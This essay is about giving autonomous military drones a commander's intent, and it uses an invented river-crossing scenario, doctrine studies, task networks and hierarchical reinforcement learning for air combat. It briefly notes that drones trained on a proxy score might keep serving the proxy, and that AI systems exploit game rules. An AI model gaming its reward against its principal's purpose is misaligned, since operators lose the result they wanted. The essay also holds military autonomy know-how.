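# Conveying commander's intent to autonomous military systems

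## What commander's intent is and what acting on it requires

Commander's intent is a short statement in which a commander tells subordinates what an operation is for and what conditions should hold when it ends. A subordinate who knows the purpose can drop a task that no longer makes sense and find another way to achieve it, without waiting for new orders. Armies developed the practice for human officers and soldiers, but they now also field drones and other uncrewed vehicles, which an enemy can cut off from their operators by jamming the radio link. Some officers and researchers have proposed giving these machines a version of commander's intent.

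Commander's intent is one element of mission command, in which the commander states what the force is to achieve and why, and lets subordinates decide how. The approach descends from *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), which Prussian reformers developed after Napoleon beat their army at Jena in 1806. The German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888, and the American Army and Marine Corps began to give it serious attention in the early 1980s (Straight, *Commander's Intent*, 1996).

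### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The current American definitions are in ADP 6-0, *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on how commanders direct their forces. *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft by a data team at the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa (USAREUR-AF), still lists the 2019 edition.

The core definition comes from joint doctrine, which all the American services share. An intent is a clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose and desired end state, and it should help subordinates get the results the commander wants "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Commanders choose the format, and the text may contain up to three things:

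- The purpose is the reason for the unit's operation, seen in relation to what the higher commander is trying to do. It is broader than the "why" in the unit's own mission statement, which the Army tells commanders not to repeat here.
- Key tasks are the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of terrain or having some effect on the enemy. They are not assignments for particular units. Commanders attach a purpose to each one, to help subordinates decide for themselves.
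- The end state is the set of conditions that the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. Commanders may describe it by relating the condition of their own force to that of the enemy, the terrain and the civilian population.

The U.S. Army considers an intent longer than a brief paragraph probably too long, because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the written order. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, had his staff draft his operation orders and wrote only the paragraph on intention himself.

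### Why intent matters once the plan has failed

An order can specify the method or the aim. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston and to damage the enemy's war resources, but left the method to him. Grant could instead have listed roads, dates and halting places. Other units can plan around orders that detailed, and the U.S. Army still accepts tighter control where many units must act in close sequence, such as in air assaults and "wet gap crossings" (crossings of water obstacles).

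While the plan holds, a subordinate who understands the purpose of an order acts the same way as one who only follows its instructions, so an observer could not tell them apart. Intent guides the staff's earlier choice of a plan, but it adds little for the subordinate in the field until something goes wrong.

On the night of 9–10 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots blew many of the 3,400 American paratroopers dropped over Sicily far from their drop zones. They had orders to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea. Small groups attacked whatever they found nearby, cutting communications lines, setting up roadblocks and ambushing enemy troops. German reports put their numbers at up to ten times the real figure. The story shows how soldiers who know their purpose can still act on it when the plan fails, but the manual credits it to a popular article, so it is better as an illustration than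 as evidence.

American doctrine makes such conduct a duty, and the U.S. Army calls it "disciplined initiative". Subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation, then act on their own to achieve the intent and report when they can. If time permits, they first try to reach the commander. If they cannot, they must depart from their orders. Before doing so, they should consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. The intent therefore also limits how far they may improvise.

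### The river-crossing example

In an invented example, a relief column must cross a river by 06:00. It can use a north bridge, a centre bridge or a ford in the south. The commander orders four unarmed drones to watch the north bridge so that the column can cross by 06:00.

At 04:30 the north bridge collapses, and the drones lose their only link to the commander. Exactly one of the other two crossings is passable, but the drones have no information about which. A drone can still report what it has found to the column if it flies close enough.

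Taken literally, the order would keep all four drones filming the broken north bridge for an hour and a half while the column drove towards it. Every drone would have done its assigned task, but the column would still be on the wrong bank at 06:00 unless it found the other crossing by itself.

To serve the purpose, the drones should instead leave, inspect the centre bridge and the ford at the same time, and get the answer to the column while it can still change its route. Even an accurate report would probably be useless if it arrived at 05:55, because the column needs time to drive to the other crossing and get over it.

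A lieutenant with four scouts in the same position would have little doubt about what American doctrine requires, since the commander is out of reach and the order no longer fits the situation. There is still a case for staying, because the commander may have wanted the north bridge watched for a reason the order left out, or may have reserved the airspace over the centre bridge for another unit. Leaving one drone behind would cover part of that risk while giving up little. The Army asks its subordinates to make this kind of judgement, and a machine that acts on intent would need to make it too.

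### From a purpose to an action

Between the commander's purpose and the subordinate's action lie four steps: formulation, communication, interpretation and implementation.

To formulate intent, a commander decides what the operation is for and puts it into words. The U.S. Army expects commanders to prepare the intent personally and to work with subordinates to make sure they understand it. A machine need not contribute ideas at this stage, but its limits constrain what the commander can usefully write. The commander has to state the purpose separately from the task and define the end state as conditions the machine can check. A drone with a camera can establish whether vehicles have reached the far bank, but it is much harder to see from the air whether the enemy has lost the will to fight.

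Communication means getting the intent to the subordinate intact. The Army prefers to do this face to face so that the subordinate can ask for clarification. Grant did it by letter and asked Sherman to send back a plan of operation. The reply showed Grant what Sherman had understood. Among other things, Sherman promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, which isn't mentioned in the passage of Grant's letter that the manual prints. A machine would need an input format that can include a purpose, and its operators would want it to show what it had understood before launch, because jamming may prevent questions afterwards.

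People can instruct a machine in three main ways:

- A formal statement expresses the goal in a language with exact rules, so that software can check whether a plan satisfies it.
- A reward function is a rule that scores a learning system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to make that score as high as possible.
- Plain language gives the intent to a language model in much the same words that an officer would read, and leaves the model to work out what they call for.

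Interpretation means working out what the intent requires in the current situation. At the river, the drones' software would have to register that the bridge is down, connect this with the column's route, and conclude that two crossings not mentioned in the order now matter more than the one that is. Human subordinates draw on common schooling, doctrine and vocabulary to do this. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, argue that a soldier could express an intent to an autonomous swarm as long as the soldier and the algorithm shared a set of contextual reference points. They want the Army to build a living inventory of such references as data. They also suggest that the software could reply with an estimate of how likely the mission is to succeed, which would partly address the problem of checking before launch. These are opinions unsupported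 by any trial, and most of the difficulty lies in establishing the shared reference points.

Implementation means choosing an action and carrying it out. To do this, a machine needs an accurate record of its own range and endurance and a planner that can generate tasks nobody loaded in advance. Flying to the ford doesn't help if the drone then lacks the battery to get within radio range of the column. The machine must also stay within its limits while it improvises.

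Failures at different steps can look the same from outside. Suppose all four drones are still over the north bridge at 06:00. The commander may have left the purpose out of the order, or the input format may have had no place for it. The software may have stored the purpose but never connected it with the collapse, or it may have made the connection but had no way to replan. Rewriting the order would fix only the first of these faults.

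One proposal avoids much of the problem by interpreting the intent before launch. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that nearly all drones need a human operator to fly, navigate and point the camera. The autonomous ones follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks without human input. He suggests loading key tasks and an end state in advance, so that a drone can revert to them if it loses its link. In his fictional reconnaissance mission, jammed drones visit preset areas in sequence, compare what their cameras detect with a list of enemy systems, and estimate the coordinates of any match without GPS. They then fly back towards where the jamming began until they can transmit.

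Corbett gives key tasks priority over the rest of the intent because discrete, well-defined tasks are the easiest part to turn into machine inputs. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it changes what the term means. For the Army, key tasks belong to the force as a whole and guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. In Corbett's scenario, they are nearly the plan itself, stored on board. Such a drone can cope with a lost link only while everything else goes as expected. At the river, it would go back to watching the north bridge.

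Official doctrine does not yet offer much more. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* (2026) describes a broad revision under way, but the changes it lists are mostly about how soldiers use small drones and defend against enemy ones.

### Three questions in one

The central question is whether a person can give a machine a purpose that it will act on when its orders no longer fit the situation. This question has three parts, and people who disagree about the answer often have different parts in mind. Evidence on one part may be of little use in answering the others.

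One could test a system's ability to infer the purpose by describing the collapsed bridge to it, asking what the commander would now want, and comparing its answer with the commander's own. The right standard is how well a competent human subordinate would do, since a subordinate will not always match the commander's intent either.

A system might answer that test correctly and still not pursue the purpose. If the drones had been scored in training on how many minutes they kept the north bridge in view, they might keep circling its wreckage even though their software could state exactly what the watch was for. The property in doubt is what AI safety researchers call intent alignment, meaning that a system is trying to do what its principal (the person it acts for) wants. The U.S. Army bases its trust in people partly on character and commitment, which soldiers come to know through shared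 training and hardship. It is not obvious what would replace that experience with a machine.

People decide whether a system may act on the commander's intent, and they may refuse even if it reliably infers and pursues the purpose. A commander might order such drones to hold their post because other units need to know where they are. The Army generally advises giving subordinates as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk permits, taking into account training, trust and any legal or ethical ambiguity. It also holds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. If the drones mistakenly leave the north bridge, the commander is responsible, even if the decision was made while the link was down.

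## Writing an intent for machines to carry out

The order is the obvious place for a machine to get the purpose it is to act on, but commanders often leave the purpose out. Intent paragraphs are fairly recent. According to the Government of Canada's *Short Bursts*, Canadian doctrine had no such paragraph as late as 1991 but treated one as necessary by 2007. A contributor to Wavell Room (2021), a British military website, complained that modern intent paragraphs confuse people, especially junior commanders. The complaint was based only on what the contributor and some peers had seen on staff exercises, but older and more careful work suggests the same.

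### What commanders leave out

In the early 1990s Gary Klein, an American researcher on decision-making, collected 97 intent statements. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and most were between 76 and 200, according to Holder (2017) in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*. Many did not follow the doctrine of the time on content or structure.

The figures on content come from 35 statements that Klein's team took from brigade and battalion exercises at the National Training Center, the U.S. Army's exercise ground at Fort Irwin, California. *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* by Keith Stewart (2009) describes the method. Klein listed seven components with the help of experienced officers, then split each statement into single-idea blocks of text and assigned each block to a component. Stewart gives exact counts for two components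 and a ranking for the rest. The middle column below applies each component to the river crossing.

| Component | What it might be for the four drones | How common in the 35 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Desired outcome | The north bridge stays in view until 06:00 | 34 statements |
| Sequence of the plan | Take off, fly to the bridge, circle it in pairs | Second |
| Reasons for the plan | The north bridge is on the column's shortest route | Third |
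| Constraints and considerations | Each battery lasts three hours | Fourth |
| Key decisions | When to call the column forward | Fifth |
| Higher purpose | The relief column gets across the river | 8 statements |
| Anti-goals (outcomes to avoid) | The column drives to a bridge it cannot use | Least common |

Of the 35 statements, 27 gave no higher purpose, the one component that would get the drones away from a collapsed bridge. Klein suspected that this was partly because the exercise had no division or corps operating above the brigades. Another possible reason, which Stewart calls speculative, is that soldiers with little freedom in how they do a job have little use for the context.

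In surveys, 76 Australian and 103 British personnel ranked the higher purpose third and fourth in importance, well above its place in the American statements. But they were judging what belongs in an intent, whereas Klein counted what commanders had written, so the difference may be between opinion and practice rather than between armies. The Australians also rated anti-goals last, and the British respondents suggested no equivalent. That is understandable, because people can usually see for themselves what would count as a disaster.

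### Too much method and too little

Over a third of the text in Klein's 35 statements was about the plan, which commanders had already set out elsewhere in the same orders.

One brigade commander at the National Training Center took pride in how clear his intent statements were. One statement began with a purpose, to protect the rear of the corps and the build-up of the forces following it, and ended with an end state. Most of the text in between described the method, specifying which unit would infiltrate to which hill, which would envelop the enemy's advance guard, and where artillery and mines would push the enemy. A subordinate who failed at his listed task had therefore failed the intent, even if he had found another way to protect the corps.

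At a briefing later in the same rotation, a battalion commander asked the brigade commander to clarify his unit's mission. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, told him to take care of one particular thing, because otherwise another task force would not be able to get through. This was arguably a better intent than the written one, because the battalion commander now knew which task came first and who depended on it. However, it worked because both men were in the same briefing and knew which task was meant, whereas a drone would need the place and the unit by name.

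The Marine Corps's staff training program reported similar faults in the *Marine Corps Gazette* (2001). Some commanders wrote several pages, or described what to do and how instead of why. Others let their staff write the intent, or used ambiguous terms. The program advised commanders to define such terms where they used them ("by defeat I mean..."), which would work just as well for a machine.

Shortening an intent helps only if the cuts remove phrases that give no guidance. Armchair General mocks a commander who wants to advance rapidly and overwhelm the enemy with violent, synchronised fire, since nobody would plan to do the opposite. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* likewise rules out phrases such as "try not to get bogged down". A drafter can test each phrase by looking for a situation in which it would change a drone's behaviour, and cut the phrase if there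 is none.

Commanders specify method, however, because it lets units predict one another. Moshe Dayan, who led the Israeli army in the Sinai campaign of 1956, said he could show a unit commander the Suez Canal on a map, give him an axis of advance and 48 hours to get there, and tell him not to signal for more men, arms or vehicles. This left Dayan with almost no means of influencing the battle. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan wrote afterwards that the brigade commanders had failed to coordinate their movements and that "our capacity for misadventure" had been limitless. His orders, as he described them, gave a target, a route and a deadline, but not what a brigade should do when its neighbour was in a fight.

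Flexibility and synchronisation therefore conflict, and armies resolve the conflict differently. Stewart uses a distinction that the American scholars David Alberts and Richard Hayes draw between "problem-solving" armies, where the commander's directive leads subordinates towards one solution, and "problem-bounding" armies, where it sets limits and any solution within them is acceptable. Stewart finds some support for placing the Americans in the first group and the British in the second, but does not claim that the evidence is conclusive or that either approach is better. Drones cannot learn their army's approach over a career as officers do, so whoever writes intent for them has to decide whether they should do what the commander would have done or anything that works within the limits.

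A 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues, summarised by Holder, suggests that commanders can prescribe less of the method without losing coordination. The experiment compared intent statements that prescribed specific courses of action with statements that gave priorities for choosing among them, such as risk and cost. Explicit priorities improved both agreement on what the commander wanted and the ability to adapt. Holder gives no figures for the size of the effect, and the result concerns human readers. Even so, it is a good reason to state priorities explicitly.

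### What a robot needs beyond the statement

Holder wrote his report for the Army Research Laboratory, which wanted to know what "intent" should mean when a soldier gives a robot spoken orders. He combined published research with advice from practitioners, and sorted robot behaviour into seven types, broadly in order of difficulty:

1. Basic commands. The robot carries an object from one point to another and chooses only the path.
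2. Ambiguous references. Told to go behind the parked car, it works out which car, and behind from whose point of view.
3. Performance conditions. It has to get somewhere undetected, and so must relate terrain and lines of sight to being seen.
4. Determining tasks. Told to search an area for threats, it decides what counts as a threat and where to look.
5. Adaptation. It notices that the situation has changed and alters its assignment, or breaks off for something more urgent.
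6. Several humans. It takes information and requests from a whole team, and decides whose to put first when they conflict.
7. No consistent human input. It has a role and an end state, and keeps choosing its own tasks.

Holder thinks only Type 4 and above really test intent, because below that, a person still tells the robot exactly what to do. The drones at the river need Type 5 to abandon the north bridge and Type 7 to carry on without the link. The levels are easy to confuse. For example, Corbett's proposed drone, which falls back on stored key tasks when the enemy jams it, could fly for a long time without human input, as in Type 7, but it would mostly be carrying out basic commands.

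Holder argues that an intent statement alone is not enough for most tasks, whether robots or people carry them out. A robot also needs a map grid that it shares with the soldiers, the relevant parts of the wider orders, the rules of engagement and the current positions of friendly, enemy and neutral people. It must also have the duties that always apply, such as responding to casualties. Holder's list also includes the implications of changes that the robot detects. These matter most at the river, where a drone can make little use of detecting the collapse if it cannot relate it to the column's route.

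All this takes work, and Holder warns that a robot will bring no benefit if the operator puts more effort into preparing it than it saves.

The framework is a benchmark for developers, and Holder left later research to build applications that would test each type. Progress since then has been uneven. Corbett describes autonomous drones that follow a rigid mission plan as still at about Type 1. Holder did not expect robots to make much use of unstated knowledge in the near term, and thought people would have to code whatever was essential as rules. Large language models have weakened that assumption, since they can take an order in ordinary English and apply a good deal of general knowledge to it. This should help most with ambiguous references and with turning a goal into tasks. Adaptation also requires a machine to keep comparing events with the purpose for hours without being prompted,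 which a machine that reads orders well may not be able to do.

### Drafting the statement

According to Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent*, how long and detailed an intent should be depends on the commander's relationship and length of experience with subordinates, and on their collective operational experience. A commander can't count on either with a drone, so an intent for a machine should be fuller than the purpose, key tasks and end state that doctrine calls for.

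The procedure below replaces key tasks with ranked priorities. Planning staffs already struggle to tell key tasks from essential, critical and tactical ones, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. A machine could also easily treat a list of tasks as the plan. Officers and machines both need the commander to state the purpose, but a competent officer would fill in much of the rest unprompted.

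1. State the purpose: who needs the result, and what for. Add that the planned method is only a plan, if that is so. Without a purpose, the machine has no basis for preferring one alternative to another when the plan fails.

2. Describe the end state in conditions that the machine can check. The Marine Corps Association suggests beginning with "Final result desired is", and attaches a reason to each of its examples, such as destroying a radar so that it cannot give early warning of later air attacks. An officer who knows the purpose can usually work out what success looks like. A machine without a stated end state may keep going after it has succeeded, or stop too soon.

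3. Rank the priorities for the case where the machine cannot have everything. An officer would guess that the column matters more than the drones, but might well be unsure whether to keep one drone at the north bridge. If the commander leaves out the ranking, the machine will still make the trade, on whatever basis its designers happened to build in.

4. List the limits that it may never cross. These cover Klein's neglected anti-goals and some of his constraints. Officers bring the law and ordinary caution with them. They cannot guess that another unit has reserved a piece of airspace, so the commander has to write that down for everyone. The list should be short, because a limit that the commander would want the machine to break in an emergency is really a priority.

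5. Say what losses are acceptable. Gustavsson and colleagues, whose 2008 work on a machine-readable intent Holder discusses, count willingness to take risks as part of a commander's personal style. Subordinates pick it up over time, but a machine needs a number. Without one, it may protect itself until the mission fails, or use up every drone on the first obstacle.

6. Give the conditions under which the intent lapses, and say what to do then. Builder and colleagues, in a 1999 RAND study that Holder also draws on, thought that an ideal command concept would include signs of its own failure and a contingency plan, though they found complete concepts rare or non-existent. An officer will generally notice that events have overtaken an order. A drone with no link could go on serving a purpose that its commander gave up an hour earlier.

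### Two statements for the river crossing

A poor statement can look quite professional:

> Conduct aggressive and continuous surveillance of the north bridge in support of the relief column. Drones 1 and 2 will circle the near bank and drones 3 and 4 the far bank, changing places every 20 minutes. End state: north bridge under observation until 06:00.

The statement's only hint of a purpose is "in support of the relief column". The word "aggressive" adds nothing, and the end state only restates the task, so four drones filming wreckage at 06:00 would satisfy it. A good lieutenant would probably still leave to look at the other crossings, so a commander could write statements like this for years without anyone noticing the fault.

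A better one follows the procedure:

> Purpose: The relief column must cross the river by 06:00. It plans to use the north bridge, but the centre bridge or the southern ford would also do.
>
> End state: Every vehicle in the column is on the far bank.
>
> Priorities, highest first: tell the column which crossing it can use, early enough for it to get there; watch that crossing until the column is over; bring the drones home.
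>
> Limits: Never report a crossing as usable unless a drone has inspected it in the past 20 minutes. Never fly above 120 metres, where other aircraft are operating.
>
> Acceptable losses: Up to three drones, but only if that gets the report to the column.
>
> Lapse: This intent lapses when the last vehicle is across, when the column turns back, or at 07:00. The drones then fly to their launch point and land.

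This is just under 150 words, within the usual range of the statements Klein collected. It's longer than the U.S. Army's brief paragraph, but a drone can store the whole text.

When the north bridge collapses at 04:30, the purpose and the end state are unchanged. The drones can no longer meet the first priority by staying where they are, but they know of two other crossings that would work. The commander did not have to predict the collapse, and the same text would apply if a broken-down lorry blocked the bridge. The lapse time also settles whether a late column should still get help, which the original order left open. Here the commander has decided that it should, for an hour. If enemy guns would cover the river from 06:00, the right answer might be the opposite, and the drones could not work that out from the deadline alone.

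Some of the wording still depends on information that the drones may lack. Whether the column can use a ford depends on the depth of the water and the type of vehicle. Some planning software would also need the whole statement in a formal notation. The commander has not said which drone should go where, so four drones that plan separately from this text could all fly to the ford and leave the centre bridge uninspected.

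## Dividing a higher purpose into tasks for a team of machines

The improved intent for the river crossing gives four drones one purpose but does not divide the work among them. Armies have the same problem at every level of command and handle it through nested intent, in which each unit's purpose serves the purpose of the unit above it. Software for teams of machines divides work in other ways, and usually passes on the task without the reason for it.

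### How one unit's task becomes the next unit's purpose

In American doctrine, each commander's intent nests within the intent two levels up, according to *ADP 6-0*. Harris, Wong and colleagues (2003), in *The Military Missions and Means Framework (MMF)*, wrote out a whole chain of this kind. Their framework is a procedure for specifying a military mission and measuring how much particular forces and equipment contribute to it. In their example, rebels have overthrown the government of a fictional country called Orangeland, and a coalition wants to restore it. The tasks run from the national level down to a single battalion:

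1. Restore the legitimate government, in order to protect national interests.
2. Establish military and civil conditions, in order to restore the legitimate government.
3. Isolate the rebel government, in order to help establish those conditions.
4. Prevent reinforcement of the capital, in order to help isolate the rebel government.
5. Block the main route into the capital, in order to prevent its reinforcement.

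Each level's task becomes the purpose of the level below it. A battalion commander who knew only the immediate purpose would stop enemy units from entering the capital but might let a convoy leave. The task two levels up is to isolate the rebel government, so traffic leaving the city matters too.

Going further up the chain would help the battalion much less. "Protect national interests" is compatible with almost anything a soldier might do at a roadblock. A drone could store all five lines, but the top ones would leave it with a lot of freedom and little guidance. Two levels seems a sensible compromise for machines too, provided that commanders write down the links between them. Commanders left these links out of 27 of the 35 American statements that Klein's team analysed.

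Software can also store the chain. *An Interoperable Framework for Distributed Coalition Planning*, by Klapiscak, Ibbotson and colleagues, describes a model in which every task points to the objective it serves and can carry the reasons and assumptions behind it. At each level, the model separates the superior's order from the subordinate's understanding of it and plan for carrying it out. A superior could compare the two, much as Grant did when he asked Sherman for a plan.

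The researchers, from IBM and the British defence laboratory Dstl, wanted to fix a problem in human headquarters. A planning team collects assumptions, constraints and options, but passes on only what the plan template requires, so the team below often has to gather its data again. NATO's planning tool produced Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, but could not export the structured plan. British and American experts had evaluated the model, though the researchers called their translation of NATO plans into it preliminary.

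### Breaking a task down by stored recipes

A hierarchical task network is a library of recipes for turning large tasks into small ones. The planner starts with a task that no machine can carry out directly. It looks for a recipe whose conditions hold, replaces the task with that recipe's subtasks, and repeats this until only basic actions remain, such as flying to a grid reference. If a recipe leads to a dead end, the planner goes back and tries another.

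For the task "find the column a crossing", a designer might store two recipes:

- If the planned crossing is intact, watch it until the column is over.
- If the planned crossing is broken, inspect every other crossing in range and report the first usable one.

At 04:30 the condition for watching the planned crossing no longer holds. The planner switches to the recipe for a broken crossing, which expands into separate inspections of the centre bridge and the ford. An officer can read the resulting plan and trace each flight back to its task. However, the planner can only combine what is in the library. If the designer had not anticipated a broken bridge, the planner could not have turned the purpose into new tasks for the drones.

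The U.S. Army explored hierarchical planning in the 1990s through its CADET project, which turned a rough battle sketch into a synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what and when. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) write in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* that CADET and several later projects worked well once somebody had described the problem precisely, but that each new weapon or tactic required a long and expensive manual revision. Goecks and colleagues were arguing for machine learning, so they had a reason to stress the alternative's faults. Still, their objection bears directly on commander's intent, which matters most when something happens that the library doesn't cover.

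### A task tree for the river crossing

A plain task network records which larger task each small one belongs to. For a drone to drop a task on its own, the tree also needs a reason for each task and a condition under which it lapses:

- Get the relief column across the river by 06:00. Reason: the troops beyond the river need relief. Lapses when the last vehicle is across, when the column turns back, or at 07:00.
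  - Find a crossing that the column can use. Reason: the column has to know where to drive. Lapses when the column is across or has turned back.
    - Watch the north bridge. Reason: the column plans to use it. Lapses when the bridge can no longer carry vehicles, or when the column takes another route.
    - Inspect the centre bridge. Reason: it could replace the north bridge. Lapses while the column is heading for another crossing that works.
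    - Inspect the ford. Reason: it could also replace the north bridge. Lapses while the column is heading for another crossing that works.
  - Keep the column informed. Reason: a survey is useless to a column that never hears the result. Lapses when the column is across or has turned back.
    - Report any crossing that closes. Reason: the column can stop driving towards it. Lapses when the column acknowledges.
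    - Report the first crossing that proves usable. Reason: the column can change its route. Lapses when the column acknowledges, or when the inspection is 20 minutes old.

If a task lapses, everything below it lapses too. Until 04:30 the two inspections are inactive, because the column is heading for a usable bridge. The collapse ends the watch on the north bridge and activates the inspections, while the tasks on the upper two levels don't change. The software must be able to check each condition, but it doesn't need a rule about collapsing bridges.

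In the model by Klapiscak and colleagues, a single task generally realises an objective, and they had not yet defined what it means for alternative tasks to serve the same objective. The lapse conditions in this tree express the either-or relation between the crossings by ending the inspection of one when the other turns out to be usable and the column is on its way there.

### Allocating the drones

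Suppose drone 3 flies to the column with news of the collapse, and drone 4 moves to where it can relay messages. That leaves drones 1 and 2 for the inspections. The table gives the minutes each would need to reach and inspect each crossing.

| | Centre bridge | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Drone 2 | 9 | 15 |

A greedy rule assigns the quickest available pairing first, then whatever remains. It sends drone 1 to the centre bridge, which takes 6 minutes, and leaves drone 2 with the ford, so both surveys are complete only after 15 minutes. If the drones swap, drone 1 takes 8 minutes for the ford and drone 2 completes the centre bridge, and with it the whole task, after 9.

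If the centre bridge is the open crossing, the greedy plan finds it after 6 minutes, while the swap takes 9. If the ford is open, the greedy plan takes 15 minutes and the swap takes 8. At even odds, the greedy plan averages 10.5 minutes and the swap 8.5. Let *p* be the probability that the centre bridge is the open crossing. The greedy plan then takes 15 − 9*p* minutes on average and the swap takes 8 + *p*, so the greedy plan is faster on average only when *p* is above 0.7. The drones have no information about which crossing is open, so they should swap.

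Auctions are a common way to make such allocations. Each machine bids on a task, here with the number of minutes it would need, and an auctioneer awards the task to the lowest bidder. If the auctioneer offers the centre bridge first and allows each drone one task, drone 1 wins it with a bid of 6 and drone 2 gets the ford, as in the greedy plan. If the auctioneer offers the ford first, drone 1 wins it with a bid of 8, and the auction produces the better plan by luck. The auctioneer can avoid depending on the order by collecting all the bids and comparing complete assignments. Two drones and two tasks allow only two assignments, and ten of each allow about 3.6 million, but standard algorithms can find the best one without trying them all.

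An auctioneer is also a single point of failure. In consensus-based allocation, each machine keeps its own list of the best bid it has seen for each task and which machine made it. Machines in radio range exchange and update their lists, and a machine that has been outbid gives up the task and bids for another. When the lists match, each machine can read its job from its own copy. This works without a commander, but common versions award tasks greedily, so the drones could agree on the 15-minute plan.

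### Commander and subordinate policies

Hierarchical reinforcement learning replaces the recipes and bids with trained behaviour. A policy is a learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. An upper policy chooses which of several lower policies controls the machine. Researchers call each choice an option and define it by the situations in which it may start, the policy that then runs, and a rule for when it stops, which serves as a lapse condition.

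Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to simulated dogfights between teams of three aircraft, with at least one F-16 and one slower A-4 on each side. They left out missiles and gave the aircraft only cannon. Each type of aircraft had three lower policies:

- Engage tries to get behind the enemy.
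- Attack tries to destroy the enemy.
- Defend tries to increase the distance to the enemy.

The researchers trained these policies in one-on-one fights against steadily harder opponents, starting with an aircraft that flew to random points and ending with a mix of the trained policies. They then froze the lower policies and trained a commander policy in three-against-three fights. The commander received 1 to 5 points for a kill, depending on the angle of attack, and minus 5 for losing the aircraft.

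"Commander" is a slightly misleading name, because no single decision-maker directs the team. Each aircraft type has one commander policy, which selects a manoeuvre for one aircraft at a time using information about that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest teammate. In a team of three, the policy has no information about the other teammate. During training, a separate network that estimates future reward has access to the whole battle, but the commander policy does not. The aircraft send each other no orders, so any coordination comes from having trained together.

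Selmonaj and colleagues report that the hierarchy improved learning efficiency and combat performance. The commander's training opponents used the same three kinds of manoeuvre, attacking 40% of the time, engaging 40% and defending 20%, so the result is little evidence of how the hierarchy would perform against an enemy that behaves differently. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related design in which a single commander policy serves all the aircraft regardless of type. This can make the team's strategy more uniform, although the aircraft keep their different capabilities.

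Results for deeper hierarchies are less encouraging. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, Black (2024) built a wargame system with learned policies at three levels: commander, manager and operator. The design resembled a military chain of command but did not improve performance in initial tests. Black had more success with a hybrid in which a learned policy made the high-level decisions and scripted agents carried them out. This may be because scripted agents behave predictably, which gives the level above something stable to learn from.

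These systems have learned to select manoeuvres, as did Lockheed Martin's policy selector for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest. None of these tests gave the commander policy a purpose and then made its usual tasks irrelevant, as the collapse does at the river. A commander policy trained only on kills and losses would have no basis for counting a column's crossing as a success. Language-model orchestrators, which assign subtasks in plain English, could at least receive the purpose as text. Games also differ from war. Goecks and colleagues trained an "artificial commander" in an adapted version of the strategy game *StarCraft II* and in a military simulator. They report that it significantly outperformed the human and doctrine-based baselines, but also cite a warning from Walsh and colleagues that games have fixed rules, which AI systems regularly exploit.

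### Tasks that outlive their purpose

If the column turns back at 05:10, a drone whose only instruction is to watch the ford will keep watching it until its battery runs low.

Klapiscak and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each task, so that software can work out the knock-on effects when one of them fails. They left full support for this to future versions of their software. Operators can load the reasons for each task before take-off, which requires no radio traffic. But news that ends a task has to be sent during the mission. Here, the column would send one message, to be passed on to every drone whose task is affected. If jamming blocks the message, only a time limit such as 07:00 will release the drone.

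Alternatively, every task could expire unless the commander renews it. With four drones and a renewal every five minutes, this would take 72 messages in the 90 minutes between 04:30 and 06:00. When the drones lost the link at the river, they would also abandon tasks that still mattered.

The dogfighting aircraft avoid the radio problem by carrying the commander policy on board. An option runs for at most 15 low-level steps before the policy chooses again, or 0.15 seconds if each step takes one tick of the simulator's clock. Choosing this often is easy, but it only helps if the policy can detect that the purpose no longer applies.

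### Subtasks that succeed while the whole fails

The planning model treats subtasks as "necessary (but not sufficient)" for the task above them. In the Orangeland example, Harris and colleagues list conditions of success and failure for each level. The battalion's attack succeeds if enemy conventional forces cannot get back into the capital. The operation fails if security troops get the rebel leaders out of the city, and the strategy fails if the rebel government goes on claiming power from an undisclosed location. Both failures could happen even if the main road were completely blocked.

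At the river, the drones might inspect both crossings, find the ford usable and tell the column in good time. If the water then proves too deep for the heaviest lorries, part of the column will not have crossed, even though every task at the bottom of the tree is complete.

Harris and colleagues deal with this by giving each level its own measure of effectiveness instead of adding up the results from below. For the drones, the top measure would be the number of vehicles on the far bank. The count is a tiny message, but somebody has to collect it and send it to a drone that can still act on it. That could occupy one of the four drones for the whole crossing, and it would need a working radio path to the others. Higher measures also take longer to assess. For example, the battalion might go home before anyone knows whether the legitimate government has stayed in power.

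### Machines that replan into conflict

If drones 1 and 2 each pick the crossing they can inspect soonest, both fly to the centre bridge and the ford goes uninspected.

Giving both drones the same allocation software does not fully solve this. Suppose drone 2 detects a headwind that raises its time to the centre bridge from 9 minutes to 16, and cannot tell drone 1. Drone 2 recalculates and assigns itself the ford, because that plan takes 15 minutes instead of 16. Drone 1, still using the old figures, also assigns itself the ford. Both drones fly there, each following the best plan for the information it has.

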